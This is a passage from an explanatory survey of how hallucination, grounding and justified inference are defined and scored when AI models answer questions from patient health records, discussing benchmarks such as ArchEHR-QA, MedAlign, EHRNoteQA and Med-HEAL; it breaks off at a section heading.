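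Llama 4 answered that she had antibiotics because of pneumonia, "as shown by a chest x-ray that indicated low oxygen levels". Low oxygen was the reason for the X-ray, and an X-ray cannot measure oxygen levels. But Llama 4 cited sentences 5 and 6, the same two as the clinician, so it scored 100% on both the strict and lenient versions. When Soni and Demner-Fushman reviewed the answer by hand, they marked the X-ray detail as refuted by the note and in conflict with general medical knowledge.

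This can happen because the formula does not take the wording of the answer into account. It also leaves out sentences without citations, and the ArchEHR-QA website warns participants that the evaluation may ignore them. A model could add an invented allergy to the end of a well-cited answer without lowering its Factuality score, as long as it cited no source for the allergy.

A good score does not show that an answer is based on the evidence it cites, either. Soni and Demner-Fushman tried three ways of producing cited answers: writing the answer and citations together, writing the answer first and adding citations afterwards, and selecting the evidence first and answering from that. Selecting the evidence first is closest to basing an answer on evidence, but it gave the lowest Factuality for all three models they tested, possibly because they used a simple similarity search to select the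 evidence. Writing the answer first gave the highest Factuality. *uic at archEHR 2026*, a paper from a team in the following year's competition, also found that answering first helped with identifying evidence.

A model that works in this order finds support for an answer it has already written, so its citations are poor evidence of how it arrived at that answer. The order may not matter to a reader who only wants to check the answer, since a supporting sentence is just as useful whether the model found it before or after writing the answer.

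### Omission as missing evidence

Factuality includes recall, so it penalizes answers for leaving things out, which a support rate does not. In another case, a woman with liver disease had fluid around her lung, and the question was whether she was getting any treatment for the swelling. Llama 4 named her two diuretics, drugs that make the body pass more water, gave the right doses, and added that her weight and urine output would need monitoring. Soni and Demner-Fushman found that the note supported what the answer included. But the answer left out the thoracentesis, a procedure in which doctors drain the fluid through a needle, and the plan for her to see liver specialists.

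The clinician's answer cited six sentences of the note. Llama 4 cited three of those sentences and one other, so its precision was 75%, its recall 50% and its F1 60%. On the strict view, the same answer would have had a support rate of about 100%.

But recall only measures which sentences an answer cites, and an answer can cite a sentence without including its information. In one case, the question was what recovery to expect for a patient leaving hospital after abdominal surgery and a bloodstream infection. The clinician explained that she would stay on antibiotics because of bacteria in her blood cultures. Llama 4 wrote only that she would need monitoring for complications "such as infection". It cited three sentences for this, two of which the clinician had cited for the bacteria and the antibiotics. Those two citations raised its recall even though its answer mentioned neither the bacteria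 nor the antibiotics.

An answer can also have perfect recall without answering the patient's question. Soni and colleagues present the case of a patient with sludge in the bile duct who asked whether medication could have flushed it out or whether ERCP was the only cure. In an ERCP, doctors pass a flexible tube through the mouth to reach the bile ducts. The note excerpt describes two of these procedures but doesn't discuss treating the sludge with drugs. The clinician's answer recounts the procedures and cites all four essential sentences and no others, which would earn 100%, but it doesn't mention medication. Answering the patient properly would have required general medical knowledge, which the guidelines for answer writers ruled out.

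### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the first tests of the dataset, on 100 cases, Llama 4 achieved the best Factuality, 51.8%, when it wrote the answer first. Its recall was 47.6%, so it cited fewer than half of the essential sentences. The program that copied similar sentences scored 46.2%, higher than five of the nine combinations of language model and method.

For comparison, an answer that cited every sentence in the test excerpts would have an F1 of about 40%. Its recall would be 100%, and its precision would be about 25% because about a quarter of the sentences are essential.

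In 2025, the organisers ran a *shared task*, an open competition in which teams work on the same data. Twenty-nine teams submitted 75 systems, and Soni and colleagues published scores for the 24 teams that described theirs. They scored the submissions with preliminary labels, then again after the annotators reconciled their disagreements. The changes in the teams' precision and recall imply that the revision reduced the number of essential sentences in the test set by about 39%. The table gives strict F1 for some teams, with their rank on that score in brackets.

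| System | Preliminary labels | Final labels |
|---|---|---|
| ArgHiTZ | 60.5% (1st) | 50.1% (12th) |
| LAILab | 60.4% (2nd) | 53.3% (7th) |
| LAMAR | 56.9% (6th) | 58.8% (1st) |
| unibuc-sd | 53.8% (8th) | 58.4% (2nd) |
| FK | 48.6% (12th) | 57.3% (3rd) |
| Organisers' baseline (Llama 3.3) | 33.6% | 43.7% |
| Citing every sentence (calculated) | about 59% | about 40% |

The formula was the same both times, so the ranks changed because the annotators revised their opinion of what each question needed. ArgHiTZ cited many sentences, which helped while about two in five were essential, whereas FK cited few and gained when the list of essential sentences shrank. Citing every sentence would have come close to winning on the preliminary labels, but 19 of the 24 teams did better than that on the final labels, so the revised scores are more informative.

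DMIS Lab dropped from first place to 19th in the overall ranking, mostly because of its Relevance score rather than the labels. The overall score averages Factuality with Relevance, which compares the wording of an answer with a reference text. The organisers had switched that reference from the note's essential sentences and the questions to the clinicians' answers, and DMIS Lab's Relevance fell from 48.8% to 15.4%.

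The organisers did not have time to fully review the answers by hand, so the results do not show how many of the winning answers contained errors like the one about the X-ray.

The 2026 edition drew 198 runs from 43 teams, according to Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2026 Shared Task*. By then the dataset had grown to 167 cases. *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) gives the split as 20 cases for development, the 100 earlier test cases and 47 further ones. The organisers divided the work into four subtasks:

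1. Rewrite the patient's post as a clinician's question of at most 15 words.
2. Select the minimal set of note sentences needed to answer the question.
3. Write an answer of at most 75 words, grounded in the note.
4. Link each sentence of a clinician's answer to the note sentences that support it.

Asking for a *minimal* set does not fit well with the original guideline, which treats every sentence giving the same critical information as essential. In the aneurysm case, sentence 2 alone might be the minimal set.

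Subtask 4 comes closest to testing whether a citation supports its statement, but it uses clinician-written answers. Models write their own answers in Subtask 3, but the measures that *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) lists for it compare texts rather than citations. None of the four subtasks directly checks whether a model's citations support the sentences it wrote.

Different systems ranked first in different subtasks. A system by Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked second at writing answers but fifth at finding evidence. The largest gains over the organisers' baseline were in the two evidence subtasks. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* describes the system that won Subtask 4, and *uic at archEHR 2026* reports an F1 of 79.8% for fifth place.

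That is far above 58.8%, the best Factuality score on the final labels in 2025. The two figures come from different tasks, and models had improved in the meantime. Still, finding the source of an existing sentence is probably easier than deciding which sentences are needed to answer a question.

### Answering in the note's own words

One way to keep unsupported statements out of an answer is to have the model write as little of it as possible. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, describe a system that answers mainly by copying. Google's Gemma 3 model selects the relevant sentences in the note. It then drafts a template for the question, such as an opening line, and the system inserts the selected sentences word for word with their sentence numbers. If the result exceeds 75 words, Gemma condenses it.

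When an answer copies sentences from the note unchanged, the model cannot alter a dose or invent a diagnosis within them, and a reader can find each sentence by its number. A system that paraphrases cannot guarantee that its sentences match the note. Copying guarantees this for each copied sentence, but it does not guarantee the answer as a whole.

An example from Kovács and colleagues shows the difference. For the aneurysm case, the template begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and the system fills it with sentences 1, 2 and 8. Sentence 8 describes the wound healing well, so the answer presents a healing wound as a reason for the surgery. The text copied from the note is accurate, but combining sentence 8 with the opening line creates a false claim. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the model-written templates can introduce such errors. The answer's strict Factuality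 would be 0.8, like most of the others.

The word limit weakens the guarantee further. Sentences in the test excerpts average about 15 words, so copying the 6.6 essential sentences of a typical case would take nearly 100 words. Many answers therefore went through the condensing step and were no longer purely verbatim. The condensed version of the aneurysm answer drops the false reason but ends with "See also" and the number of sentence 8. That citation no longer supports any statement, but it would still count in the score.

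Copying sentences does not help a system choose the right ones. Under the final labels, only 34.3% of the sentences that the KR Labs system cited were essential, and 42% were neither essential nor supplementary. If a chosen sentence is out of date or wrong, the system will copy it unchanged.

The copied text is also written for doctors. ArchEHR-QA leaves rewriting it in everyday language to a later step, but simpler wording would not add an explanation missing from the note, such as why a ruptured aorta needs immediate treatment.

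## The view that an answer is right when it matches an expert's answer

A doctor who has read the chart can make many of these decisions in advance. If she writes an answer for the relative of the man with the ruptured aneurysm, she chooses which facts it needs, how much to explain and which inferences are safe. Graders can then compare an AI's answer with hers. On this view, an answer is right if it agrees with the *reference answer*, which an expert wrote or approved.

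Comparing an answer with a good reference answer can catch problems that the two earlier methods miss. A support rate doesn't count omissions, and ArchEHR-QA's citation score doesn't measure what an answer's sentences say. The comparison also saves expert time, because an expert has to review the patient's record only once per question, however many models researchers test. *MedAlign* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which reviewing a single patient's record could take 30 minutes or more.

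### Clinicians as authors and graders

Fleming and colleagues asked clinicians at Stanford what they would want from an AI assistant inside the record system. Fifteen clinicians sent in 1,314 questions and instructions, such as a request to summarise the patient's last annual physical. The researchers paired some of these requests with the full records of 276 real patients. Clinicians wrote reference answers to 303 of the paired requests and could consult outside sources as well as the record.

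Nine clinicians then graded answers from six models without knowing which model had written which. They marked an answer as incorrect if it met any of three criteria:

- It was clinically inappropriate, given the information in the record.
- It contained errors that would change the clinical interpretation if someone corrected them.
- It did not address the instruction.

Error rates ranged from 35% for the best version of GPT-4 to 68% for MPT-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The models date from 2023, and the rates cover errors of every kind because Fleming and colleagues did not measure hallucination separately. A content filter blocked at least one version of GPT-4 on 44 of the 303 instructions, probably because the records described parts of the body. The graders counted the resulting error messages as incorrect answers. Excluding those 44 instructions raised one version's accuracy from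 60.1% to 69.9%.

MedAlign also shows how much experts' answers to a simple question can vary. Three clinicians answered a question about whether a woman had ever taken a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and all three said yes. One listed four statins and her trouble with each. Another listed two and explained that she had stopped them because of muscle pain and because they did not work. The third only named the same two. The dataset presents all three as gold-standard answers, but if a model reproduced one of them, its answer would be incomplete by the standard of another.

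### References that began as AI drafts

*EHRNoteQA* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) has 962 questions, each about a different MIMIC-IV patient with one to three discharge summaries. GPT-4 drafted 1,000 questions with answers, and three clinicians each reviewed about a third of them. The clinicians removed 38 questions, reworded 206 of the rest and changed 338 answers.

Some of the changes were large. Asked for a patient's diagnosis on leaving hospital after his second admission, GPT-4 answered seizure disorder and polysubstance abuse, and the clinician changed this to constipation. The other 624 answers (65%) are GPT-4's own, approved by one clinician. Approval is a weaker guarantee of correctness than having the clinician write the answer from scratch, because a reviewer can easily accept a plausible draft.

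To grade a model's answer, Kweon and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the discharge summaries, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asked for a score of 1 or 0. An answer scored 0 if it wrongly stated that the question could not be answered from the record. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes gave different scores for identical input, so the researchers ran it five times and took the most common score. GPT-4 scored highest of the 27 models tested. It may have had an advantage, because it had drafted the reference answers and the grader was a closely related model.

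### How a mismatch becomes a hallucination

Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, used these reference answers to build a dataset of hallucinations. BioMistral-7B, a small medical model chosen because it is prone to hallucinate, answered all 962 questions. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer conveyed the same key clinical facts or conclusions as the reference. It accepted 614 answers and rejected 348 (36.2%), and every rejected answer went into the dataset as a hallucination case.

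That definition covers much more than made-up information. The table lists the six error types Liao and colleagues describe, with their examples. The last column shows what a claim-by-claim check against the record would probably find.

| Error type | Model's answer | Reference answer | Check against the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Two discharge drugs | The same two, plus warfarin and atorvastatin | Supported |
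| Fabrication | A nail to fix a fracture | Total hip replacement | Unsupported |
| Reasoning failure | Pneumonia, the first working diagnosis | Heart failure, the final diagnosis | Contradicted, if the claim keeps the word "final" |
| Specificity | Potassium was "low" | 3.1 mEq/L | Supported |
| Context confusion | Bypass surgery, from the first admission | Valve replacement, from the second | Unsupported, if the claim keeps the admission |
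| Temporal error | Antibiotics started after the culture results | Started two days before | Contradicted |

The omission is a serious failure, since a patient who doesn't know she is on warfarin could come to harm. But everything in the answer is true of her, and most people would not call it a hallucination.

Whether a vague answer counts as a hallucination also depends on how detailed the reference is. In one EHRNoteQA draft, GPT-4 described how staff treated a patient whose bowel had stopped working after surgery: nothing by mouth, intravenous fluids and aggressive bowel treatment. The reviewing clinician shortened this to "supportive care". A model that answered only "supportive care" would match the reference, while one that called a patient's potassium low would not.

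In their results, Liao and colleagues used three broader categories, which could overlap. GPT-4o labelled 341 of the 348 rejected answers (98.0%) as having factual errors, 286 (82.2%) as having incomplete reasoning and 18 (5.2%) as having fabricated sources. They conclude that most of the hallucinations came from failing to combine evidence in the record and that few were pure inventions. The numbers support this only weakly, because a category that covers 98% of the cases hardly distinguishes between them, and an invented operation could count as a factual error without being a fabricated source.

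One of their examples does fit the conclusion well. Asked whether a patient's haemoglobin had improved between two dates, BioMistral gave both values correctly, 9.0 and 11.6, but answered that it had not. A check against the record would support both numbers and reject only the "no", which is an ordinary mistake in reasoning.

Some of the errors may have a simpler cause, the length of the records. BioMistral's accuracy was 74.1% on patients with one discharge summary and 38.9% on those with three. The model can process about 4,000 tokens at once, but the records with three summaries average about 5,100, so a typical one would not fit.

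The 36.2% figure therefore comes from one weak model under a broad definition. In a later comparison in the same paper, Qwen3-8B, a newer general-purpose model of similar size, answered 92.4% of the questions correctly. BioMistral answered 53.8% correctly, ten points below its earlier score.

### What the medical students found

Three medical students checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 answers, using the same information it had. Two had finished their core clinical rotations. The third was a first-year student and was consistently stricter than the others. Agreement among the three was low, with a kappa of 0.287 (0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement). Liao and colleagues took the majority vote as the correct label, and GPT-4o matched it on 94 of the 100 answers.

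This is less impressive than it looks. The students' majority accepted 87 of the 100 answers, so a judge that approved everything would have matched them 87 times. GPT-4o caught 11 of the 13 answers that the majority rejected. It also rejected four that the majority accepted, which means that more than a quarter of the 15 "hallucinations" it found in the sample were false alarms by the students' standard. (The paper describes the sample as including 37 rejected answers, which does not fit these results.)

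GPT-4o could also reach the right verdict for a poor reason. In one case, the reference answer says that "phosphomax", presumably the bone drug Fosamax, caused a stress fracture, which surgeons treated with a hip replacement. BioMistral's answer gave a fall as the cause and described a different operation. The human reviewer rejected the answer because both details were made up. GPT-4o rejected it too, but its explanation was about the drug's correct name and how doctors typically treat such fractures, with no mention of the fall. These explanations would mislead anyone using them to study why models hallucinate.

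### Scoring by similarity

ArchEHR-QA compares answers with references by formula, without an AI judge. Its *Relevance* score is the mean of six measures of text similarity, each scaled to run from 0 to 100:

$$\text{Relevance} = \frac{\text{BLEU} + \text{ROUGE} + \text{SARI} + \text{BERTScore} + \text{MEDCON} + \text{AlignScore}}{6}$$

The six measures compare different things:

- **Word overlap:** BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that the two texts share. SARI, which comes from research on simplifying text, looks at which words a writer kept, added or deleted.
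- **Embedding similarity:** BERTScore represents each word in context as a list of numbers and pairs it with the closest word in the other text, so "doctor" can match "physician".
- **Concept overlap:** MEDCON compares the medical concepts, such as drugs and diseases, that the two texts mention.
- **AlignScore:** a trained model estimates how far one text supports the information in the other.

Soni and Demner-Fushman calculated Relevance against the clinician's answer and, separately, against the question combined with the note's essential sentences. The second reference takes less work to produce and can be used when nobody has written an answer. The table compares Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI that had the best Relevance among the language models, with the simple program that copies note sentences.

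| Measure | Mixtral, against clinician's answer | Copying, against clinician's answer | Mixtral, against note sentences | Copying, against note sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 6.8 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| ROUGE | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.9 | 37.3 |
| SARI | 53.1 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 72.3 |
| BERTScore | 42.5 | 30.4 | 28.9 | 38.8 |
| MEDCON | 40.2 | 35.0 | 37.9 | 44.1 |
| AlignScore | 35.8 | 34.0 | 52.9 | 66.1 |
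| **Relevance** | **33.8** | **30.3** | **33.4** | **45.0** |

The copying program came second to last of the ten systems when its answers were scored against the clinicians' answers, but first by more than 11 points when the same answers were scored against the note sentences. Soni and Demner-Fushman attribute this to the measures' bias towards shared wording. Answers copied from the note will resemble its sentences, whether or not the program picked the ones that answer the question.

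An answer can score well against a clinician's answer and still have a serious gap. Among the Llama 4 answers that Soni and Demner-Fushman reviewed by hand, the one with the highest Relevance score was about the woman with liver disease and fluid around her lung. That answer left out the procedure to drain the fluid, but it repeated some of the clinician's phrases almost word for word, including one about preventing a "reoccurrence of the pleural effusion".

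The 2026 competition required answers to use only information from the notes, according to *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). But *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* reports that the organisers scored them with the same six measures. An answer that broke the rule would lose points only to the extent that it differed from the reference answer.

### When matching and grounding come apart

The statin question shows how a grounded answer can lose to a false one. Suppose the reference is the shortest of the three clinicians' answers, "Yes, this patient has been on pravastatin and simvastatin before." A simple measure of word overlap, similar to the most basic form of ROUGE, is

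$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

The clinician who listed four statins used 32 words, eight of which match the ten-word reference, so that answer scores 16/42, or 0.38. MPT-7B-Instruct's answer was "No, she has never been on a statin before." Four of its nine words match, so it scores 8/19, or 0.42. The false answer scores higher because it is short and the measure gives "never" no more weight than any other word. A competent AI judge would not rate the false answer higher. It might still mark down the longer answer for listing extra drugs if given only the short reference, which is a reason to give it the record as well.

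An AI judge could have more trouble with Llama 4's answer about the 88-year-old woman, which says the chest X-ray indicated low oxygen. The clinician's answer also mentions the X-ray and low oxygen, so concept overlap would not expose the error. Both answers give pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotics, so a judge looking for the same key clinical facts, as in Med-HEAL, could reasonably accept Llama 4's answer. A judge checking each claim against the note should reject the detail about the X-ray.

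## The view that sound medical inference and knowledge are justified

Clinicians often need an answer that nobody has written in the record. A radiologist reading a brain scan may suspect bleeding and want to know whether the patient's history makes it likely. The notes may mention recent brain surgery in one place and a blood thinner in another without connecting the two. *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) tested two language models on questions of this kind. In one example, a model combined those two facts as evidence for a haemorrhage, and this evidence received the top rating, "very useful". Some tasks that users gave Scout at Duke were also of this kind.

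Clinicians also use outside knowledge when they write reference answers. In the aneurysm case, for example, one explained that a rupture is fatal without repair.

On this view, a claim that is unsupported by the record can still be acceptable. It is unacceptable if it is *unjustified*, meaning that neither the record nor sound medical reasoning from the record backs it. ChatEHR's check fails any fact that a reader needs outside knowledge to work out. A grader who accepts sound inference instead checks whether that knowledge is correct and applies to the patient.

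### From two blood results to a recommendation

Suppose a woman in hospital with a serious infection has taken ibuprofen every day since Sunday. On Monday her creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, is 1.0 mg/dL. On Wednesday, 48 hours later, it is 2.1. No note mentions acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. If someone asks how her kidneys are doing, an answer could include any of these claims:

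| Step | Claim | What it needs besides the record |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Her kidney blood test got worse | Knowing what creatinine measures |
| Calculation | Her creatinine more than doubled in 48 hours | Arithmetic |
| Applying a diagnostic criterion | She has acute kidney injury | The published criteria |
| Proposing a cause | Ibuprofen caused it | Evidence about timing, mechanism and other possible causes |
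| General knowledge | Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys | A textbook |
| Recommendation | She should stop taking ibuprofen | Knowledge of the risks and of her other needs |

Most people who hold the strict view would accept the first two claims. The diagnosis is where the views separate. The usual criteria come from a 2012 guideline by Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), an international group. *Predictive model for acute kidney injury in critical patients with pulmonary embolism* sets them out. A patient has acute kidney injury if her creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or by at least 50% above its baseline within seven days. Low urine output for six hours or more also qualifies. This patient meets both of the creatinine criteria, if 1.0 was her baseline:

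$$2.1 - 1.0 = 1.1 \geq 0.3 \qquad\qquad \frac{2.1}{1.0} = 2.1 \geq 1.5$$

A rise in serum creatinine to between 2.0 and 2.9 times the baseline makes the acute kidney injury stage 2 of three. Anyone who accepts the two creatinine results and the criteria has to accept the diagnosis, even though no doctor wrote it down. The model's answer combines the record with a published rule and adds no guesses about the patient.

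Published rules change, so graders need to know which edition applies. According to KDIGO's *acute kidney injury* page, a draft of a 2026 guideline has been through public review, and its revised definitions include markers of structural damage as well as kidney function. KDIGO's review form for the draft defines the condition by abnormalities "in the appropriate clinical context", which leaves more to judgement than two thresholds do. Under the draft, doctors should also establish a baseline creatinine for every patient with suspected kidney injury.

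Blaming the ibuprofen for the kidney injury takes much more evidence. *Drug-induced acute kidney injury*, a study of patients at a Brazilian hospital, required at least 24 hours of exposure before the injury and a plausible way for the drug to cause it. The researchers also had to weigh the drug against the patient's other risks. Here the timing and mechanism fit ibuprofen, but the infection could explain the injury too. *The 6R's of drug induced nephrotoxicity* warns that when a critically ill patient develops kidney injury from sepsis, doctors may struggle to tell whether an antibiotic is adding to the damage. It is similarly hard to tell whether ibuprofen contributed here.

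Experts who have the whole record can disagree about whether a drug caused a patient's kidney failure. In *Shortcomings of Administrative Data to Derive Preventive Strategies*, two reviewers independently examined 31 hospital patients with kidney failure and their 741 prescriptions. They agreed on whether a drug caused the kidney failure in 25 cases (a kappa of 0.62), but they chose the same drugs for assessment in only 13. The study found no causal link to any drug in 11 cases, and attributed eight of those to the effects of surgery. An AI answer that names one drug as the cause without qualification may therefore be more definite than a specialist's could be.

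The recommendation doesn't depend on knowing the cause. A doctor would usually stop ibuprofen in a patient with a new kidney injury because it could make the injury worse, whether or not it caused it. So the last claim in the table is better justified than the claim about the cause, although it seems to go further beyond the record.

The general statement about ibuprofen is the easiest of the six to verify, but it can mislead. "Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys" suggests that the drug harmed this woman's kidneys when it comes directly after her blood results. A claim-by-claim check would mark the sentence as true and miss the suggestion.

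### Summaries of calls about heart attacks

Raters sometimes penalise inferences that they have no medical objection to, as happened in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026). When a patient with a suspected heart attack needs to move to a better-equipped hospital, a doctor there discusses the case by phone with the referring doctor. The doctor who later treats the patient may not have heard the call. Wrenn and colleagues took 31 such calls to Vanderbilt University Medical Center from the first half of 2024, transcribed them with software, and had GPT-4o summarise the transcripts.

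Seven resident physicians rated the summaries, with two assigned to each. They listened to the call and scored the summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including freedom from hallucinations, which the study defined as information "not verifiable in the call audio". Summaries averaged 4.4 on this quality, tied with thoroughness for the lowest score, and 4.6 for accuracy.

The raters' comments help explain the lower score. In several summaries, GPT-4o used the vital signs or a description of the patient as pale or sweaty to infer whether the patient was haemodynamically stable (roughly, whether blood pressure and circulation were adequate). In another, it inferred hepatic encephalopathy (confusion caused by liver failure) because the doctors had mentioned an altered mental state and a history of cirrhosis. The raters did not report these inferences as inaccurate, but they labelled them as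 hallucinations because nobody had stated them on the call.

The prompt encouraged some of these inferences because it included requests for "any vitals or information about hemodynamic stability" and for the number of minutes since the chest pain began. Seven of the 31 summaries (23%) contained inferences about time that the call did not explicitly mention. A model could therefore lose marks for doing the requested calculation.

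The same score also counted real errors. Several times, a doctor on the call said a drug was ready or under consideration, and the summary listed it as given. Wrenn and colleagues suggest that future studies score fabrication and valid inference separately, and describe their hallucination score as a possible worst case.

However, a statement "not reported as inaccurate" may still be wrong. The raters had only the call to judge from, and the study did not follow up the patients. Confusion in someone with cirrhosis can also come from an infection, a drug or a bleed in the brain, so hepatic encephalopathy was a reasonable suspicion, but the summary stated it as a diagnosis.

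The source was also a phone call, not a patient record. A record might contain a later test that confirms the encephalopathy or rules it out, and a model answering from the record should find it. The study is good evidence of how raters treat inferences under a strict definition, but its scores do not apply to answers from records.

### How much of the difference is inference

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, tried to measure how much the hallucination rate depends on the definition of hallucination. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and has a commercial interest in a lower rate. They used a language model to write clinical notes from 100 transcripts of doctors' visits and had an AI judge check the notes twice. The first time, the judge had to mark as a hallucination any claim that the transcript did not directly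 state. The second time, it could also accept paraphrases and any "medically reasonable inference", and it could look up terms in medical reference sources. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% under the first rules and 9.1% under the second. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

Much of the difference arose because the first judge tested wording more than support, so it is weaker evidence for accepting inference than it appears. In the one case that the paper breaks down claim by claim, the second judge reversed ten of the first judge's objections. Five of these concerned different words for the same thing, such as "emesis" for vomiting or the generic name of a blood pressure drug for its brand name. Few supporters of the strict view would call those claims hallucinations, because the transcript entails them. The similarity between 9.1% and 10.4% also doesn't show that the second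 judge and the annotators objected to the same claims.

The other five reversals do involve inference, and one is a good argument for this view. The patient is allergic to penicillin, and his doctor is testing him for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes stomach ulcers. The note includes a plan to treat him without penicillin if the test is positive. The doctor never said this, but the standard treatment includes amoxicillin, a penicillin, so the inference could protect the patient, and a rule that discouraged models from making it would be hard to defend.

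Two others are harder to accept. The note describes the patient as "in no acute distress", which the judge's rules allow if his vital signs are normal, but the published transcript contains no vital signs. The note also includes a plan to consider referring him to a specialist if his symptoms persist. That is standard care, but a plan in a clinical note records what the doctor decided, and this doctor hadn't mentioned a referral. The same words would be fine as a suggestion in an answer to a clinician's question.

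Vachhani and colleagues sort claims into five tiers: direct statements, paraphrases, inferences, "speculated overreach" and contradictions. They accept the first three. The difficult boundary is between inference and overreach, and their main example of overreach doesn't help locate it because the example is a contradiction. A patient says he has no family history, but the note records a family history of diabetes.

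A better test is the published note's statement that the man has a "15 pack-year history" of smoking. One pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year. The figure looks like a calculation from the transcript, but the man told the doctor only that he had smoked for about 15 years, not how much he smoked per day.

### Definitions that bring in medical knowledge

Including medical knowledge in the definition of hallucination can make it stricter rather than more lenient. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) uses a rating form that requires claims to be both grounded in the input and medically sound. A diagnosis that is absent from the input is a hallucination even if it is medically sound, and so are "unsupported temporal/causal inferences". A claim can also fail because it is medically false, for example if it gives an impossible dose range.

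Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, use a more lenient definition. They gave seven models 80 complicated cases from a Chinese cardiothoracic surgery department and asked what to do. They defined a hallucination as a recommendation or rationale that conflicts with current clinical guidelines or contradicts the case data. A strict rule would make little sense here, since a record can hardly entail a recommendation that no doctor has made yet. OpenAI's o1, the best model, hallucinated at least once in 6% of cases, and the worst model did so in 31%. The two surgeons who reviewed the responses were also supposed to look for statements "not supported by the case information", a broader test that is not part of the formal definition.

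The same study's scale for rating decisions comes close to the idea of an unjustified claim. The top score requires "No redundant or unjustified decisions", and lower scores allow more of them. But the wording combines two different faults. An extra scan may be redundant but reasonable, while an operation with no basis in the case is more serious.

*Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* describes a task even closer to question answering from a record. Investigators questioned a language model that played simulated patients based on written screenplays. If the model gave an answer that was not in the screenplay, two evaluators judged whether the new content was "medically congruent and reasonable". They counted it as a problematic hallucination only if it was not. This works for a fictional patient because nothing outside the screenplay can make an invented detail false.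 An invented detail about a real patient, such as a cough last week, can be false even if it is medically reasonable.

Kim and colleagues (2025) define medical hallucination more broadly, as incorrect or misleading medical information that could harm clinical decisions or patients. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* points out that this definition covers biased conclusions and errors of reasoning as well as false facts. Kim and colleagues attributed more than 64% of the hallucinations they identified to limits in reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. Heydari and Alavi advise caution with that figure because it comes from one study and dataset. If it holds more widely, models could have the medical knowledge they need and still draw unsound conclusions from a patient's record.

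The kidney example shows how far these definitions differ. The table applies each one to two claims about the woman with the infection.

| Definition used by | "She has acute kidney injury" | "Ibuprofen caused it" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrenn and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Huang and colleagues | Acceptable | Probably acceptable, since nothing contradicts it |
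| *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* | Acceptable | Probably acceptable, since it is medically reasonable |
| Kim and colleagues | Acceptable | Hallucination if it is misleading enough to affect her care |

The stricter two reject a diagnosis that follows from published criteria. Two of the others would probably accept a cause that nobody has established.

### Plausible guesses

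This view could accept plausible-sounding guesses as justified. Language models are good at producing details that usually occur together, and raters are most likely to find those details reasonable.

Ahsan and colleagues tested two models, Flan-T5 XXL and Mistral-Instruct, which are small and old by current standards. Three radiologists checked the evidence the models gave for suspected diagnoses and found that 9.4% of Flan-T5's evidence and 4.9% of Mistral's was not in the notes. Some of the invented evidence was medically plausible. For a patient with suspected demyelination, the loss of the insulating layer around nerve fibres, Flan-T5 reported numbness and tingling in the arms and legs, which are typical signs of the condition but did not appear in this patient's notes.

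The prompt format also affected how readily the models found evidence. The researchers paired 40 notes with conditions that the patients did not have. When a single prompt asked for both a verdict and the reasons, Flan-T5 answered "no" for only 7.5% of the notes and Mistral for 27.9%. When the researchers asked for the verdict first, and for reasons only after a "yes", both models correctly answered "no" every time.

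Invented causes can be just as convincing. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 summarised 70 simulated primary care records. One summary mentioned a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". That is a very common reason to increase the dose, so a rater who asked only whether it made sense would have accepted it. But a rater checked the record and found that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient was tolerating the drug, and that the blood test for control had not yet been repeated.

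Whether an inference counts as sound also depends on who judges it. The two raters of each heart attack summary gave matching scores only 62% of the time, and their average kappa was 0.19 (slight agreement). Five summaries had notably worse agreement than the rest. One rater gave the lower average score in four of the five, and often commented on inferences. With a different pair of raters, the same summaries could have scored considerably better.

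Separating the facts about the patient from the reasoning about them partly addresses these problems. Ahsan and colleagues first asked the radiologists whether the evidence was present in the note and, only if it was, whether it was relevant to the suspected diagnosis. The numbness and tingling fail the first question, however well they fit the diagnosis. An automated version of the check lists each condition the model gives as a risk factor or sign, looks for it in the note, and then separately decides whether it really is a risk factor for or sign of the diagnosis.

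This keeps invented facts out, but it does not settle whether ibuprofen injured the woman's kidneys. The drug is in her record and the medical link is real, so the answer to both questions would be "yes". The remaining issue is how strongly the AI's answer should claim that ibuprofen caused the injury.

### Marking an inference as an inference

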